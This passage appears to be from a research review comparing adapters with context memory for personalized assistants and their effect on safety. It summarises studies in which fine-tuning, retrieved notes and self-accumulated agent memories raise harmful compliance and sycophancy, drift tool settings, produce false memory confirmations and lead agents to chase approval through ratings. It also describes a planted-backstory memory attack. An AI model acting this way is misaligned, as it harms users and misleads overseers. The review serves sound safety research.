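| 20 | 0.0016 | 99.8% | 0.0004 |
| 40 | 0.0256 | 97.5% | 0.0016 |
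| 80 | 0.4096 | 66.4% | 0.0064 |

An operator who tested Ruth's adapter after 20 steps would find almost nothing wrong. After 80 steps, the probability of the typical safe answer would have fallen by a third.

The fourth-power law does not cover fine-tuning on harmful examples, which Springer and colleagues treat as a separate case. Such examples push directly against refusals, so in the toy model b would start moving at once, in proportion to t, and the damage would grow as t². Qi, Panda and colleagues used harmful examples when they found that a model lost much of its safety in two steps, so their result need not conflict with the slow start described above. The model's harmful-compliance rate had risen by 20.9 points after two steps and by 74.9 after four, a factor of 3.6. Doubling the number of steps would multiply the damage by 4 under t² and by 16 under the fourth-power law, so the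 result is much closer to t². This is only a rough check, because a compliance rate is not the same quantity as a loss of log-probability.

Guo and colleagues found severe damage after 25 steps of training on harmless data, which could fit either pattern. Ordinary helpful answers might work against refusals from the first step. Or the damage might begin at t⁴ with strong curvature and a high learning rate, in which case 25 steps could already be a long training time. Compliance rates alone won't easily distinguish the two, because a model that always picks its most likely next token keeps refusing until a compliant opening becomes more likely than a refusal, then switches all at once. Smooth damage can therefore look sudden, whether it grows as t² or t⁴.

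The law can hold only for a limited stretch of training. At the start, even a slight direct push on the sensitive directions outweighs the curved path, because t² is larger than t⁴ when t is small. Later, the approximation behind the law stops being accurate. The published proof also has a gap. It allows an error that grows as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the proof needs a further argument to show that the error cannot cancel the damage. Finally, the law assumes smooth gradient descent on the weights themselves. Real systems train on random batches with optimizers that rescale each step, and LoRA changes A and B instead of W.

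Springer and colleagues did not plot damage against training time, so their experiments do not test whether damage grows as the fourth power of training time. They did confirm that safety depends on relatively few directions, and they calculated how far each final weight change overlapped with those directions. With full fine-tuning, the more harmful datasets generally had higher overlap scores, with one exception. With LoRA, the scores did not clearly track the harm. Because the scores were taken at the end of training, the researchers could not use them to tell whether the weights curved into the sensitive directions or headed there from the start. Measuring the curvature directly would have taken too much computation.

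The paper calls the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but that applies only where the three conditions hold. Gemma's tiny changes and the two Llama adapters that did no measurable harm suggest the effect can be too small to matter for some models and datasets.

### Damage in the last layers

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the last ones determine the next word. Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model can still recognize a harmful request, but that its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal.

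One study took a Llama model trained with about 10,000 extra safety examples and compared it before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. It used a technique called the logit lens to see which words the model would choose if it had to answer at each layer, then subtracted the score of the strongest compliant word from the score of the strongest refusing word. Before fine-tuning, the refusing words overtook the compliant ones in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusing words' scores still rose, but the compliant words' scores rose earlier and ended higher.

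Guo and colleagues then copied the safe model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is unsurprising, because the model does almost nothing between the final layer and the choice of word, so copying that state nearly copies the answer. The more informative result is that copying the state from earlier layers had less effect, which means that the fine-tuned model's remaining layers could start from a safe state and still produce compliance.

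Another measurement points to the last layers. Guo and colleagues calculated how sharply small weight changes would affect refusals. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity had fallen in the middle layers but risen 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's matrices. For science questions, the same measure rose only 1.2-fold. If refusals become this sensitive, each new update to a continually trained adapter might disturb them more easily than the one before. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so they did not test this.

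The damage is easy to repair, which suggests that the model can still recognize harmful requests. Starting the fine-tuned model's answers with "I'm sorry" cut the harmful-compliance rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In the version with 256 extra safety examples, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. Ten safety examples reversed the damage from 100 harmless ones.

These findings fit Qi, Panda and colleagues' account. A change in the last layers can switch the first word from refusal to compliance, and the apology works by supplying that word. The link with the curvature theory is looser. Guo and colleagues selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful ones. Training on them still raised the three Llama versions' rates to between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' warning that a harmless starting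 direction gives limited protection, but it doesn't show that curvature was the cause.

### Differences from one user's adapter

None of these experiments used one person's conversations. Alpaca and Dolly cover many subjects, and the narrower datasets each cover a single task. Ruth's history would mix several subjects in one person's style. Training on it might do less damage, because the assistant would have written much of the text, or more, because it would keep reinforcing the same blunt openings. The experiments also usually trained a model once on a fixed dataset, whereas a personal assistant could keep updating for years.

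The safety tests are narrow, consisting mostly of plainly worded requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for instructions on committing a crime. A model with an adapter could pass them all and still give dangerous advice in response to a question that doesn't call for a refusal, such as telling a user that a cracked flue can wait.

The open models in the harmless-data experiments with Alpaca, Dolly, math and summaries were also small, with between one and eight billion weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, lost refusals in 2023, but it is several generations old. Antonelli and colleagues found that plain test-time updates did not weaken safety training in a 120-billion-weight model, but those updates were not ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger frontier models are equally fragile, and add that models trained for safety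 by other methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, may respond differently.

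## How memory in the context changes a model's behaviour

Context-level memory leaves the safety-trained weights unchanged, but a model computes each answer from its weights and its input together. If W stands for the weights, q for a request and m for the notes placed beside it, the answer comes from

p(y | m, q; W)

and a change in m can alter the answer just as a change in W can. A developer that tests refusals with no notes in the input has not tested the assistant Ruth uses, which reads several lines about her before each question.

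### How a note reaches the model

In a typical memory system, a language model reads a finished conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping. An embedding model then converts each note into a list of numbers, v, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request arrives, the system converts it into a list q and scores every note by cosine similarity:

S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

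The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system copies the few highest-scoring notes into the model's input, next to the request.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Similarity* that this score measures whether two texts cover similar topics, not whether the note should influence the answer. Suppose Ruth once said that she hates waiting for her boiler at home to warm up, and now asks her assistant to book a pressure test on a customer's boiler. If the lists had only two numbers, one for boilers and one for time, the request might be (0.8, 0.6) and the note (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.96, so the system adds the note to the context, even though her impatience at home is no reason to shorten the test.

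### Harmless memories and harmful requests

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to test whether ordinary memories affect refusals. (This is a different team from the Guo and colleagues who studied fine-tuning damage in the last layers.) They took long, harmless conversation histories for ten fictional users, about hobbies, work and plans, and had five memory systems write and retrieve notes from them. They gave each model 750 harmful requests, either with three retrieved notes or with none. An automatic judge, which agreed with human raters on 96.3% of a sample, labelled each answer as harmful or not.

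| Model | No memory | Lowest rate with memory | Highest rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

The harmful-compliance rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The smallest relative increase was 15.8% (3.7 percentage points) and the largest was 243.7% (21.9 percentage points).

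Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation", in which a memory provides an innocent explanation for a harmful request. In their example, a model with notes about a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires. In Qwen3-8B, adding notes made the model's internal activity on harmful requests more like its activity on harmless ones.

The effect depends on what the notes are about, so longer input alone doesn't explain it. Adding harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or depression, made GPT-4o more compliant mainly with harmful requests on a matching subject. For harmful requests on other subjects, its compliance rate stayed level or fell.

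The team also wrote 1,986 harmful requests that fitted the users' own lives. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered these about as often as the ordinary harmful requests, but with notes from the MemOS system it answered far more of them. The rise was largest for Deborah, a user who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine.

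Detailed memories seem to do more damage than abstract ones. Mem0, which stores fairly abstract notes, had the smallest rise on four of the five models. A full account of a camping trip plausibly gives a model more material for an innocent explanation than the line "enjoys the outdoors". But the memory systems differ in many other ways. A-Mem, which Guo and colleagues class as detailed, had the largest rise on two models but the smallest on GPT-4o.

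Some of the requests are borderline, such as a user asking whether to sell sex, so not every answer counted as harmful is a serious failure. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, but Zhang and colleagues ran a harsher version of the test on newer ones. In their version, a simulated attacker first plants an innocent-looking backstory in the memory. Without memory, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered none of the harmful requests. With the planted backstory, GPT-5.1 answered between 11% and 14% and Claude between 17.5% and 22%, depending on the memory system.

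### Agreement with remembered beliefs

Zhang and colleagues also tested users with no bad intentions. They ran six models with three memory systems and with OpenClaw, the personal assistant that OpenClaw-RL trains. In 200 sycophancy tests, the memory held a belief of the user's and the request called for an objective answer. The average failure rate rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. (The results they list for each model average slightly more, from 39.8% to 45.1%.)

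The averages hide large differences between models. The ranges below cover the four memory setups, and the last two columns are for tool calls, the commands an assistant uses to operate other software.

| Model | Sycophancy, no memory | Sycophancy, with memory | Tool-call failures, no memory | Tool-call failures, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.5% | 76.5–90.0% | 31.4% | 40.0–65.7% |
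| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.0% | 47.5–53.5% | 54.3% | 65.7–74.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 32.5–34.5% | 48.6% | 62.9–85.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.5% | 7.5–8.5% | 28.6% | 37.1–48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0% | 35.5–43.5% | 45.7% | 82.9–97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5% | 37.0–42.0% | 22.9% | 77.1–91.4% |

Memory can make a model less accurate even when the notes are true and relevant. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested only cases in which the memory was accurate and relevant to the question, and accuracy still fell from 96.0% without memory to 77.3% with it. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these changed in the direction the memory suggested.

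These percentages fit a test of 75 questions, with 72 right answers before and 58 after, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The questions came from three benchmarks designed to expose misuse of memory, so accurate notes would presumably mislead a model much less often in ordinary use.

Ning and colleagues give the example of a user who is a cardiologist. An assistant that knows this can reasonably use technical terms with her. But if she prefers treatment A and the patient's records support treatment B, her profession is no reason to recommend A. Similarly, a true note that Ruth repairs boilers for a living should affect how her assistant explains a flue problem, but not whether it calls the flue safe.

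### Tool calls that follow a user's personality

When an assistant calls a tool, it chooses settings that users rarely inspect, such as how thoroughly to check data before saving it. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) studied whether stored notes about a user's private life affect these settings in work tasks. In one scenario, the memory records that the user skims novels, and the assistant then chooses a quick check instead of a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalog.

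They wrote 105 such scenarios around traits such as impatience and thrift. For each one, they counted how many critical settings the model set to a worse value with memory than without it. Notes about the trait made 38% to 83% of the settings worse, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for equally detailed notes about neutral matters. The trait itself therefore caused most of the drift.

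These are worst cases, because the team revised each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible. The notes also sometimes shared words with the settings, such as "quick". When the team replaced them with notes from other scenarios, chosen to have no such overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

Real tools have settings of this kind too. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly listed tools as vulnerable. Tests on a sample induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools but only 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In a code-hosting tool, a note about the user's relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make public a project containing regulated health data.

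The tool-call columns in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, who reused the 105 scenarios. Their introduction gives an average failure rate of 5.1% without memory, but their detailed results average 38.6%, rising to between 61% and 76% with memory. The detailed results suggest that the models often chose poor settings even without memory, and did so considerably more often with it.

### Examples that a model continues

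Emergent misalignment can also arise without fine-tuning, when harmful examples in the prompt make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of the prompt causes this.

One experiment presented Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, in two ways. In one version, each piece appeared as an assistant's answer to a user's question, followed by a new question. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. The new questions came from a standard set of 64, most of them about other subjects.

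Fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned when the advice was framed as documents. Framing it as an assistant's answers raised the rate by 30.0 percentage points for the financial advice and 31.6 for the sports advice. Excluding every question close to money, danger, illegality or medical safety barely changed the gap.

An explicit request to continue in the same style had a similar effect, raising the misalignment rate for the financial documents from zero to 68.0%. The same request with safe documents produced no misaligned answers, so misalignment required both harmful text and a cue to imitate it.

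Susceptibility varies widely between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Even on Gemini, a system message (the operator's standing instructions) that labeled the text as untrusted evidence cut the rate from 40–56% to zero in four tests.

A note that Ruth wants blunt answers is more like the document version because it is information about her. A memory that replays old exchanges as earlier turns of the conversation is more like the examples, and so is a saved procedure that the assistant follows on later jobs. If the assistant had told Ruth in several of the replayed exchanges that cracked flues could wait, a susceptible model might keep giving similar advice. However, Liu and colleagues did not test personal memories, and few real histories would contain eight reckless answers in a row.

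### Notes that lead to other notes

In most of these experiments the researchers controlled what went into the memory, and removing a note would have ended its influence immediately, because the model's weights had not changed. Deletion is less reliable when an assistant writes its own notes, since it can base a new note on an answer that the deleted one influenced.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the first steps of this process in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. In the first of two conversations, a simulated user made a doubtful claim, and the assistant could write any notes it chose. In the second, the assistant had only those notes, and the user asked three neutral questions. One user insisted that throwing belongings away was never right and promoted a method called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant saved this as the user's preference. When the user later asked for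 a decluttering guide for a client, the assistant wrote one that instructed the client to catalog every item using that method.

The team ran 1,600 tasks on each of 16 models with two assistant frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. Later answers relied on the user's claim 68.1% of the time if the assistant had saved it and 35.6% if it had not. Part of this gap may arise because assistants tend to save claims they would have relied on anyway. But the gap appeared in all 32 combinations of model and framework.

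In 38.8% of runs, the note also gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. "Ruth thinks a cracked flue can wait" might become "a cracked flue can wait", leaving no way to tell in a later conversation that this was only her opinion.

Newer models failed much less often. GPT-5.5 failed 71% of the time on Hermes-Agent and 53% on OpenClaw, while GPT-6 Sol failed 15% and 13% of the time. Even so, a saved note more than doubled the newer generation's failure rate. The framework also mattered. GLM-5.1 failed 70% of the time on Hermes-Agent and 21% on OpenClaw.

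Mao and colleagues stopped after the second conversation, so they did not measure whether the affected answers produced further notes. This could happen in Hermes-Agent, which rewrites its user profile in the background, and in ChatGPT, which draws memories from past chats in the same way. Suppose Ruth's assistant uses the note about flues to advise a customer, then records the advice and later builds it into an inspection procedure. Deleting the original note would leave the recorded advice and the procedure in place.

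Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Remembering More, Risking More* that safety violations became more frequent as office assistants and tool-using agents accumulated memories, even without an attacker. Changing the order of the experiences made no difference, so the accumulated content caused the increase. This shows that the risk grows with use, but not that bad notes lead to more bad notes.

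Mao and colleagues tried four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. Editing the stored note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation, but it reduced failures only from 36.3% to 30.3% on Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% on OpenClaw. In the main experiment, this model had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so many of its failures probably occurred without a saved note. A strong instruction not to save such claims reduced failures to the level of runs with nothing saved. Learning from users' objections, as PAHF does, would help less here, because people seldom object when an assistant agrees with them.

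### Better selection, structure and abstraction

One response to these findings is to choose notes more carefully. Zhang and colleagues built MemGate, a small network of nine million weights that sits between the memory search and the model. For each note it produces a list g of numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies the note's own numbers by them, and scores the result:

S′(q, v) = (q · (g ∘ v)) / (‖q‖ ‖g ∘ v‖)

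Here ∘ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. If MemGate shrank the boiler number in Ruth's note to a tenth of its value, the note's similarity to her request would fall from 0.96 to 0.66, and a more useful note could replace it.

In the team's own tests with GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, MemGate cut leakage of memories into unrelated subjects from 27.0% to 3.5%, and compliance with harmful requests that followed planted backstories from 16.8% to 4.4%. The model also scored slightly better on a test of remembering past conversations. But sycophancy fell only from 33.5% to 31.5%. A user's belief about flues is highly relevant to a question about flues, so a relevance filter is unlikely to exclude it.

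A second approach is to organize the notes by subject before the model reads them. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues report in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory* that grouping notes into subjects chosen for each memory reduced leakage in all seven models they tested, by about 8% on average. Grouping them into fixed subjects reduced it in six of the seven.

Ning and colleagues compared both remedies with several others, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same retrieved notes for every method. The failure rates below are averages over five memory systems.

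| Remedy | Leakage into unrelated subjects | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 79.5% |
| Instruction to avoid sycophancy | 34.7% | 72.0% |
| Check whether each note is needed | 24.8% | 77.1% |
| Notes grouped by subject | 36.0% | 76.7% |
| MemGate | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| MemAdapter | 29.7% | 54.1% |

Neither MemGate nor grouping reduced leakage in this comparison. That may be partly because Ning and colleagues applied every method after the search had chosen the candidate notes, which left MemGate less to filter out. But the result also means the large improvements in the MemGate paper may not carry over to other models and setups.

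MemAdapter, the team's own method, did best on sycophancy by controlling how the model uses a note rather than whether the model receives it. The model first generates different tasks in which the note might come up and identifies what the note could legitimately support in each. It then determines how much the note should affect the current request, writes an answer, and checks each main point against its source. This requires several extra stages of computation, and the model still failed more than half of the sycophancy tests. On another benchmark, MemAdapter raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy, but with three of the five memory systems it made the model worse at using personal notes appropriately.

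Guo and colleagues tried a simpler fix of the same kind for harmful requests. Before answering, the assistant looks for notes that might make the request seem innocent and adds a reminder not to treat them as justification. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of complying with harmful requests from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS and from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU, both below its 23.1% rate without memory. A-Mem's rate fell less, to 24.1%, and its score for recalling past conversations dropped by almost a fifth.

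It is less clear whether storing more abstract notes helps. PS-Bench suggests that it does, but Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often removed the personal setting from a note and stored the preference as a general rule. For example, "Ruth hates waiting for her boiler at home" becomes "Ruth prefers speed", which then seems to apply to safety tests. According to Ning and colleagues' summary, *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) also found that extracting short notes from a conversation can strengthen a user's mistaken beliefs. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarizing the whole exchange, substantially reduced the effect.

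These findings are compatible if different details have different effects. The story of a camping trip can make a harmful request look innocent, so leaving it out may help the model keep refusing such requests. Details of who made a claim and what it applied to help the model judge how far to rely on it. A note such as "Ruth said in May that she thought the crack in her own flue could wait; the assistant disagreed" is longer than "cracked flues can wait", but much less likely to mislead.

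## Experiments that compare weights with context

In PS-Bench, stored notes made models answer harmful requests more often, and in other studies fine-tuning on harmless data did the same. These results don't show which way of storing personal data is worse, because the studies used different models, data and tests.

A fair comparison keeps the base model, the user's data and the test questions the same, and changes only where the system stores the data. A researcher could take Ruth's last 500 messages, for example, and build four versions of her assistant. In the table, R is each version's harmful-compliance rate:

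| | No adapter | Adapter trained on her messages |
|---|---|---|
| **No notes** | R(neither) | R(adapter) |
| **Notes taken from her messages** | R(notes) | R(both) |

The difference that would settle the question is

R(adapter) − R(notes)

PS-Bench measured the effect of notes, R(notes) − R(neither). The fine-tuning studies measured something like R(adapter) − R(neither), but they used other models and did not train on a single person's data. Subtracting one effect from the other makes sense only if both were measured on the same model with the same user history.

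Even with the same history, the two methods can differ in strength. More passes through the data or a higher learning rate makes an adapter stronger, and a very weak adapter would look safe because it had learned almost nothing about Ruth. The researcher should compare versions that help Ruth about equally. Training each adapter several times would also be wise, since Fraser and colleagues found that the random seed alone can shift results by several points.

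Comparisons should also give both methods a similar chance to do well. For example, *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) trains a shared adapter to use examples in the prompt before comparing this approach with private adapters, so the context method is trained too. *User as Engram* (2026) adds a check for side effects by measuring how well each personalized model still predicts ordinary text.

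### Style in the weights, facts in the context

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared private LoRA adapters with retrieval on the same base model, Qwen3-4B. The retrieval version put five passages from the user's history into the prompt.

The style test used 50 people who had each posted at least 50 short stories on a public writing forum. Deng held back five stories per author, hid the last 100 characters of each, and measured the probability the model gave to the real ending. Results are in nats (natural-log units) per token, so a gain of g nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^g.

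| Version | Average log-probability | Gain | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | −3.455 | – | 3.2% |
| Five retrieved passages | −3.395 | +0.060 | 3.4% |
| Whole history in the prompt | −3.379 | +0.076 | 3.4% |
| Private adapter | −2.982 | +0.473 | 5.1% |

The adapter raised the typical probability by 60%, compared with 6% for retrieval. The adapter did better than retrieval for all 50 authors and on 240 of the 250 endings.

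A reader might not notice the difference, though. When the adapter and retrieval versions each wrote their own ending, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the adapter's 59.8% of the time, counting ties as half. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the adapter more strongly, but Amazon's Nova Premier slightly favored retrieval. Deng, the only human judge, compared 30 pairs blind, choosing the adapter's ending in 23 and retrieval's in six, with one tie. Sonnet split the same 30 pairs evenly.

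The second test asked the model about facts from the histories of 50 fictional people, which Claude had written. The paper presents these people as the same 50 users, but they are different from the story authors, and their adapters had a higher rank and were trained for more passes through the data. For each person, the model answered six questions about facts in the history and six about plausible facts missing from it, such as whether the person had ever mentioned a peanut allergy.

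| Version | Correct when the fact was present | Correct when the fact was absent |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with an instruction to abstain | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 56.3% or 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with an instruction to abstain | 42.0% or 70.7% | 53.3% |

(The paper gives two different figures for each adapter's recall and does not explain why.)

When a fact was absent, the retrieval version correctly indicated this 99.0% of the time and the adapter 8.7%. But only the retrieval version had an instruction to say "no, we have not discussed that" if nothing relevant turned up. Adding a similar instruction raised the adapter's score to 53.3%, which reduced the gap from 90.3 to 45.7 percentage points. Deng treats the two instructions as identical, although the adapter's version is worded differently and also prohibits making up a memory.

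The retrieval version's 99.0% on absent facts is less impressive given its 35.3% on present ones. A model that denied everything would score 100% on absent facts and zero on present ones, and the retrieval version leaned toward denial. The two scores average about 67% for retrieval and either 48% or 62% for the adapter with the instruction, depending on which recall figure is right. On the combined score that Deng uses, the higher recall figure would put the adapter ahead, 0.611 to 0.521.

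It is also odd that retrieval seemed to miss so many facts. According to the paper's appendix, each history was about 3,000 characters, or roughly 750 tokens, so five passages of 256 tokens would hold all of it. If so, the search can't have missed anything, and the model's answers contradicted facts that were in its prompt.

### Why an adapter can't tell that a fact is missing

An adapter learns facts about a user by training on questions that the user's history answers. None of these examples has the answer "you never told me that", so nothing in training makes that reply more likely. Deng's adapters reached a loss of almost zero, meaning they had memorized their training answers nearly perfectly. They had learned to answer questions about the user confidently, and they did so even when the history didn't contain the answer.

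Suppose Ruth asks, "Did I tell you about the gas leak at number 14?" If her job notes are in the context, the model can search them and find no mention of a leak. It can't search an adapter this way, because an adapter only changes which words are likely to come next, and the most likely reply may be a fluent "Yes, you mentioned it in March." An assistant that falsely confirms that a flue was inspected last year could be dangerous even if it refused every harmful request.

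The training data could include questions about facts the user never shared, with "you haven't told me" as the right answer. That might make the model more cautious, but the adapter would still contain no record to check.

Deng also switched off part of each adapter in layers 21 to 35 of 36, the part that acts on the matrices that determine what the model looks for in earlier text. This raised the score on absent facts from 40.3% to 73.3% and lowered the score on present facts from 42.0% to 22.3%. Switching off the same part in layers 5 to 19 changed each score by no more than three points. Deng concludes that the same weights produce both the correct memories and the invented ones.

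A simpler explanation is that removing the most active part of an adapter makes the model more like the base model, which has no memories of the user to recall or embellish. If the model still had the instruction to abstain, as the starting scores suggest, it would then abstain more often. The experiment can't rule this out because the paper gives no score for the base model with that instruction.

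### Real reviews and a second model

On real data from 50 users in the LaMP benchmark, Deng's adapters predicted the right star rating for 31.5% of product reviews. Always guessing five stars would have been right 59.5% of the time. About a fifth of the answers weren't a single number, because the model wrote "4/5" or continued writing the review.

Deng reports that forcing the model to answer with a digit from 1 to 5 raised accuracy to 100%, and concludes that the adapters had learned the ratings but stopped following instructions. The published counts don't support this. Of 200 answers, 159 were already single digits, and 96 of those were wrong. Forcing a digit would normally leave those 96 wrong, so accuracy could reach 52% at most. The perfect score may count valid answers instead of correct ones. On a second set of questions, the forced answers were right 60% of the time, about the same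 as always guessing five.

A shortage of data is a more likely cause. These adapters were trained on about five reviews per user. In the OPPU tests, where users had an average of 960, the adapter beat retrieval on product ratings. Deng gives no retrieval score for the real reviews, so this part of the study doesn't compare weights with context.

The style result did not carry over to a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adapter's lead over retrieval shrank from 0.413 nats per token to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. The Llama adapters were still poor at recognizing missing facts, doing so 3.0% of the time, or 17.7% with the instruction, compared with 96.7% for retrieval. Deng suspects that Llama's heavier preference training makes private adapters work less well. But the two models also differ in size and pretraining, and the adapter settings were chosen for Qwen.

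So the evidence that adapters have trouble with missing facts is stronger than the evidence that they are good at style. It still comes from a single researcher using synthetic users, and the paper's figures sometimes conflict. Deng did not test refusals, so the study doesn't show whether adapters or notes weaken safety training more.

### Agents that learn from their own work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety after both kinds of learning in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents learned from their own work rather than from a particular user.

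Some of the agents changed their own weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. All four models tested with this method, which had 7 billion or 14 billion weights, became less safe. After training, one of the 7-billion-weight models gave safe answers to 59.5% of harmful requests. Further safety training raised this only to 62.75%, still below its original rate. A 70-billion-weight Llama model that trained on planning tasks also became less safe, as did an agent that operates a computer. The computer agent began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and to click on phishing links it had avoided.

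Other agents kept their weights fixed and accumulated text. A coding agent with a 480-billion-weight Qwen model worked through a set of real software bugs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then put those strategies in its context and gave it 160 requests for malicious code:

| | Refused | Produced harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With its own strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
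| With its strategies, labeled "for reference only" | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The remaining answers were neither refusals nor successful malicious code. The rise of 20 percentage points in harmful code is close to the largest rise in PS-Bench, even though the strategies were about fixing bugs. The comparison was with an empty memory, so it doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the rise or whether any long, task-focused text would have had the same effect.

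Records of what people liked also caused problems. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records linked a bad habit with high ratings. With those records in context, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose, in more than 60% of cases, actions that had pleased people before but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the records. In one case, a medical assistant told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. An assistant can therefore learn from stored text, as well as from training on feedback, to chase approval, although the researchers designed these records to mislead.

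The coding agent's 45-point fall in refusals isn't comparable to the damage from self-training. The coding agent had 480 billion weights and practiced on real bugs, while the self-trained models had between seven and 70 billion and practiced on invented problems. The two routes shared only one safety test, the malicious-code requests, and the models tested on it had different starting points. Two of the four Absolute Zero models also began as plain pretrained models. The study shows that both routes can make an agent less safe, but not which does more damage.

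Shao and colleagues also suggest that safety declines gradually when weights change and can collapse suddenly when memory grows. In their self-training runs, safety drifted down over 200 steps. In a simulated customer-service agent, it held steady until about round 60, when the agent gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to favor refunds. But this pattern comes from very few runs. They tested the service agent on only ten questions at a time, and they smoothed the self-training curves, which would hide any sudden drop. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety also declined steadily as memory grew, with agents complying with harmful requests increasingly often as they stored more records of carrying out harmful tasks. Storing refusals instead made the agents safer but less useful.

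### The same conversation with updates on and off

Feng and colleagues found that identical hostile conversations led to more harmful compliance when session-persistent weight updates were on than when they were off. Most of this difference disappeared when the updates used harmless text.

This is a much closer match than the agent study, because the model and the user's messages stay the same. But the messages are in the context either way, and the weight changes are added to them. In Ruth's four-assistant terms, the experiment measures R(both) − R(notes), with the conversation in place of the notes. That is the right number for a company deciding whether to switch on updates in an existing chat service, but it doesn't show that an adapter alone would be worse than context alone.

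The result with harmless text suggests that the content of the updates matters more than updating itself, at least within a single conversation. The experiment did not test the thousands of harmless updates that a personal assistant might make over several years.

### Other matched comparisons

Several comparisons from 2026 are well matched but measure how well the assistant knows its user. In *Latent Personal Memory* (2026), context did better than LoRA on both models in one comparison:

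| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 36.84 | 48.30 |
| Retrieval | 31.88 | 42.42 |
| LoRA | 22.92 | 39.70 |
| Latent Personal Memory | 30.05 | 44.70 |

The gap between retrieval and LoRA was nine points on the smaller model and less than three on the larger one. The paper is named after a method that has features of both notes and adapters. It turns the user's history into soft prompts, which are learned lists of numbers that go into the model's input in place of words. The model's weights stay fixed, so this counts as context, but Ruth couldn't read soft prompts any more easily than an adapter.

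In contrast, *ProTTT* reports that adding a written profile of the user made the model perform worse on several tasks than it did without personalization, while private LoRA adapters generally gave a small improvement. A short profile leaves out much of what a full history contains, so the two papers may disagree partly because they put different text in the context.

The next table shows how closely each comparison matched its conditions.

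| Study | Base model | User data | Other differences | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng, style | Same | Same stories | None obvious | Prediction of an author's words |
| Deng, facts | Same | Same histories | Wording of the instruction to abstain | Recall and recognition of missing facts |
| *Latent Personal Memory* | Same | Same users | Amount of history in the prompt | Personalization |
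| *ProTTT* | Same | Same users | Profile as text, history for the adapter | Personalization |
| Wang and colleagues | Same | Same simulated users | How each method learned from feedback | Sessions needed to learn a preference |
| Shao and colleagues | Different | No individual users | Tasks, learning methods and most tests | Safety |
| Feng and colleagues | Same | Same messages | Context present in both conditions | Harmful compliance |

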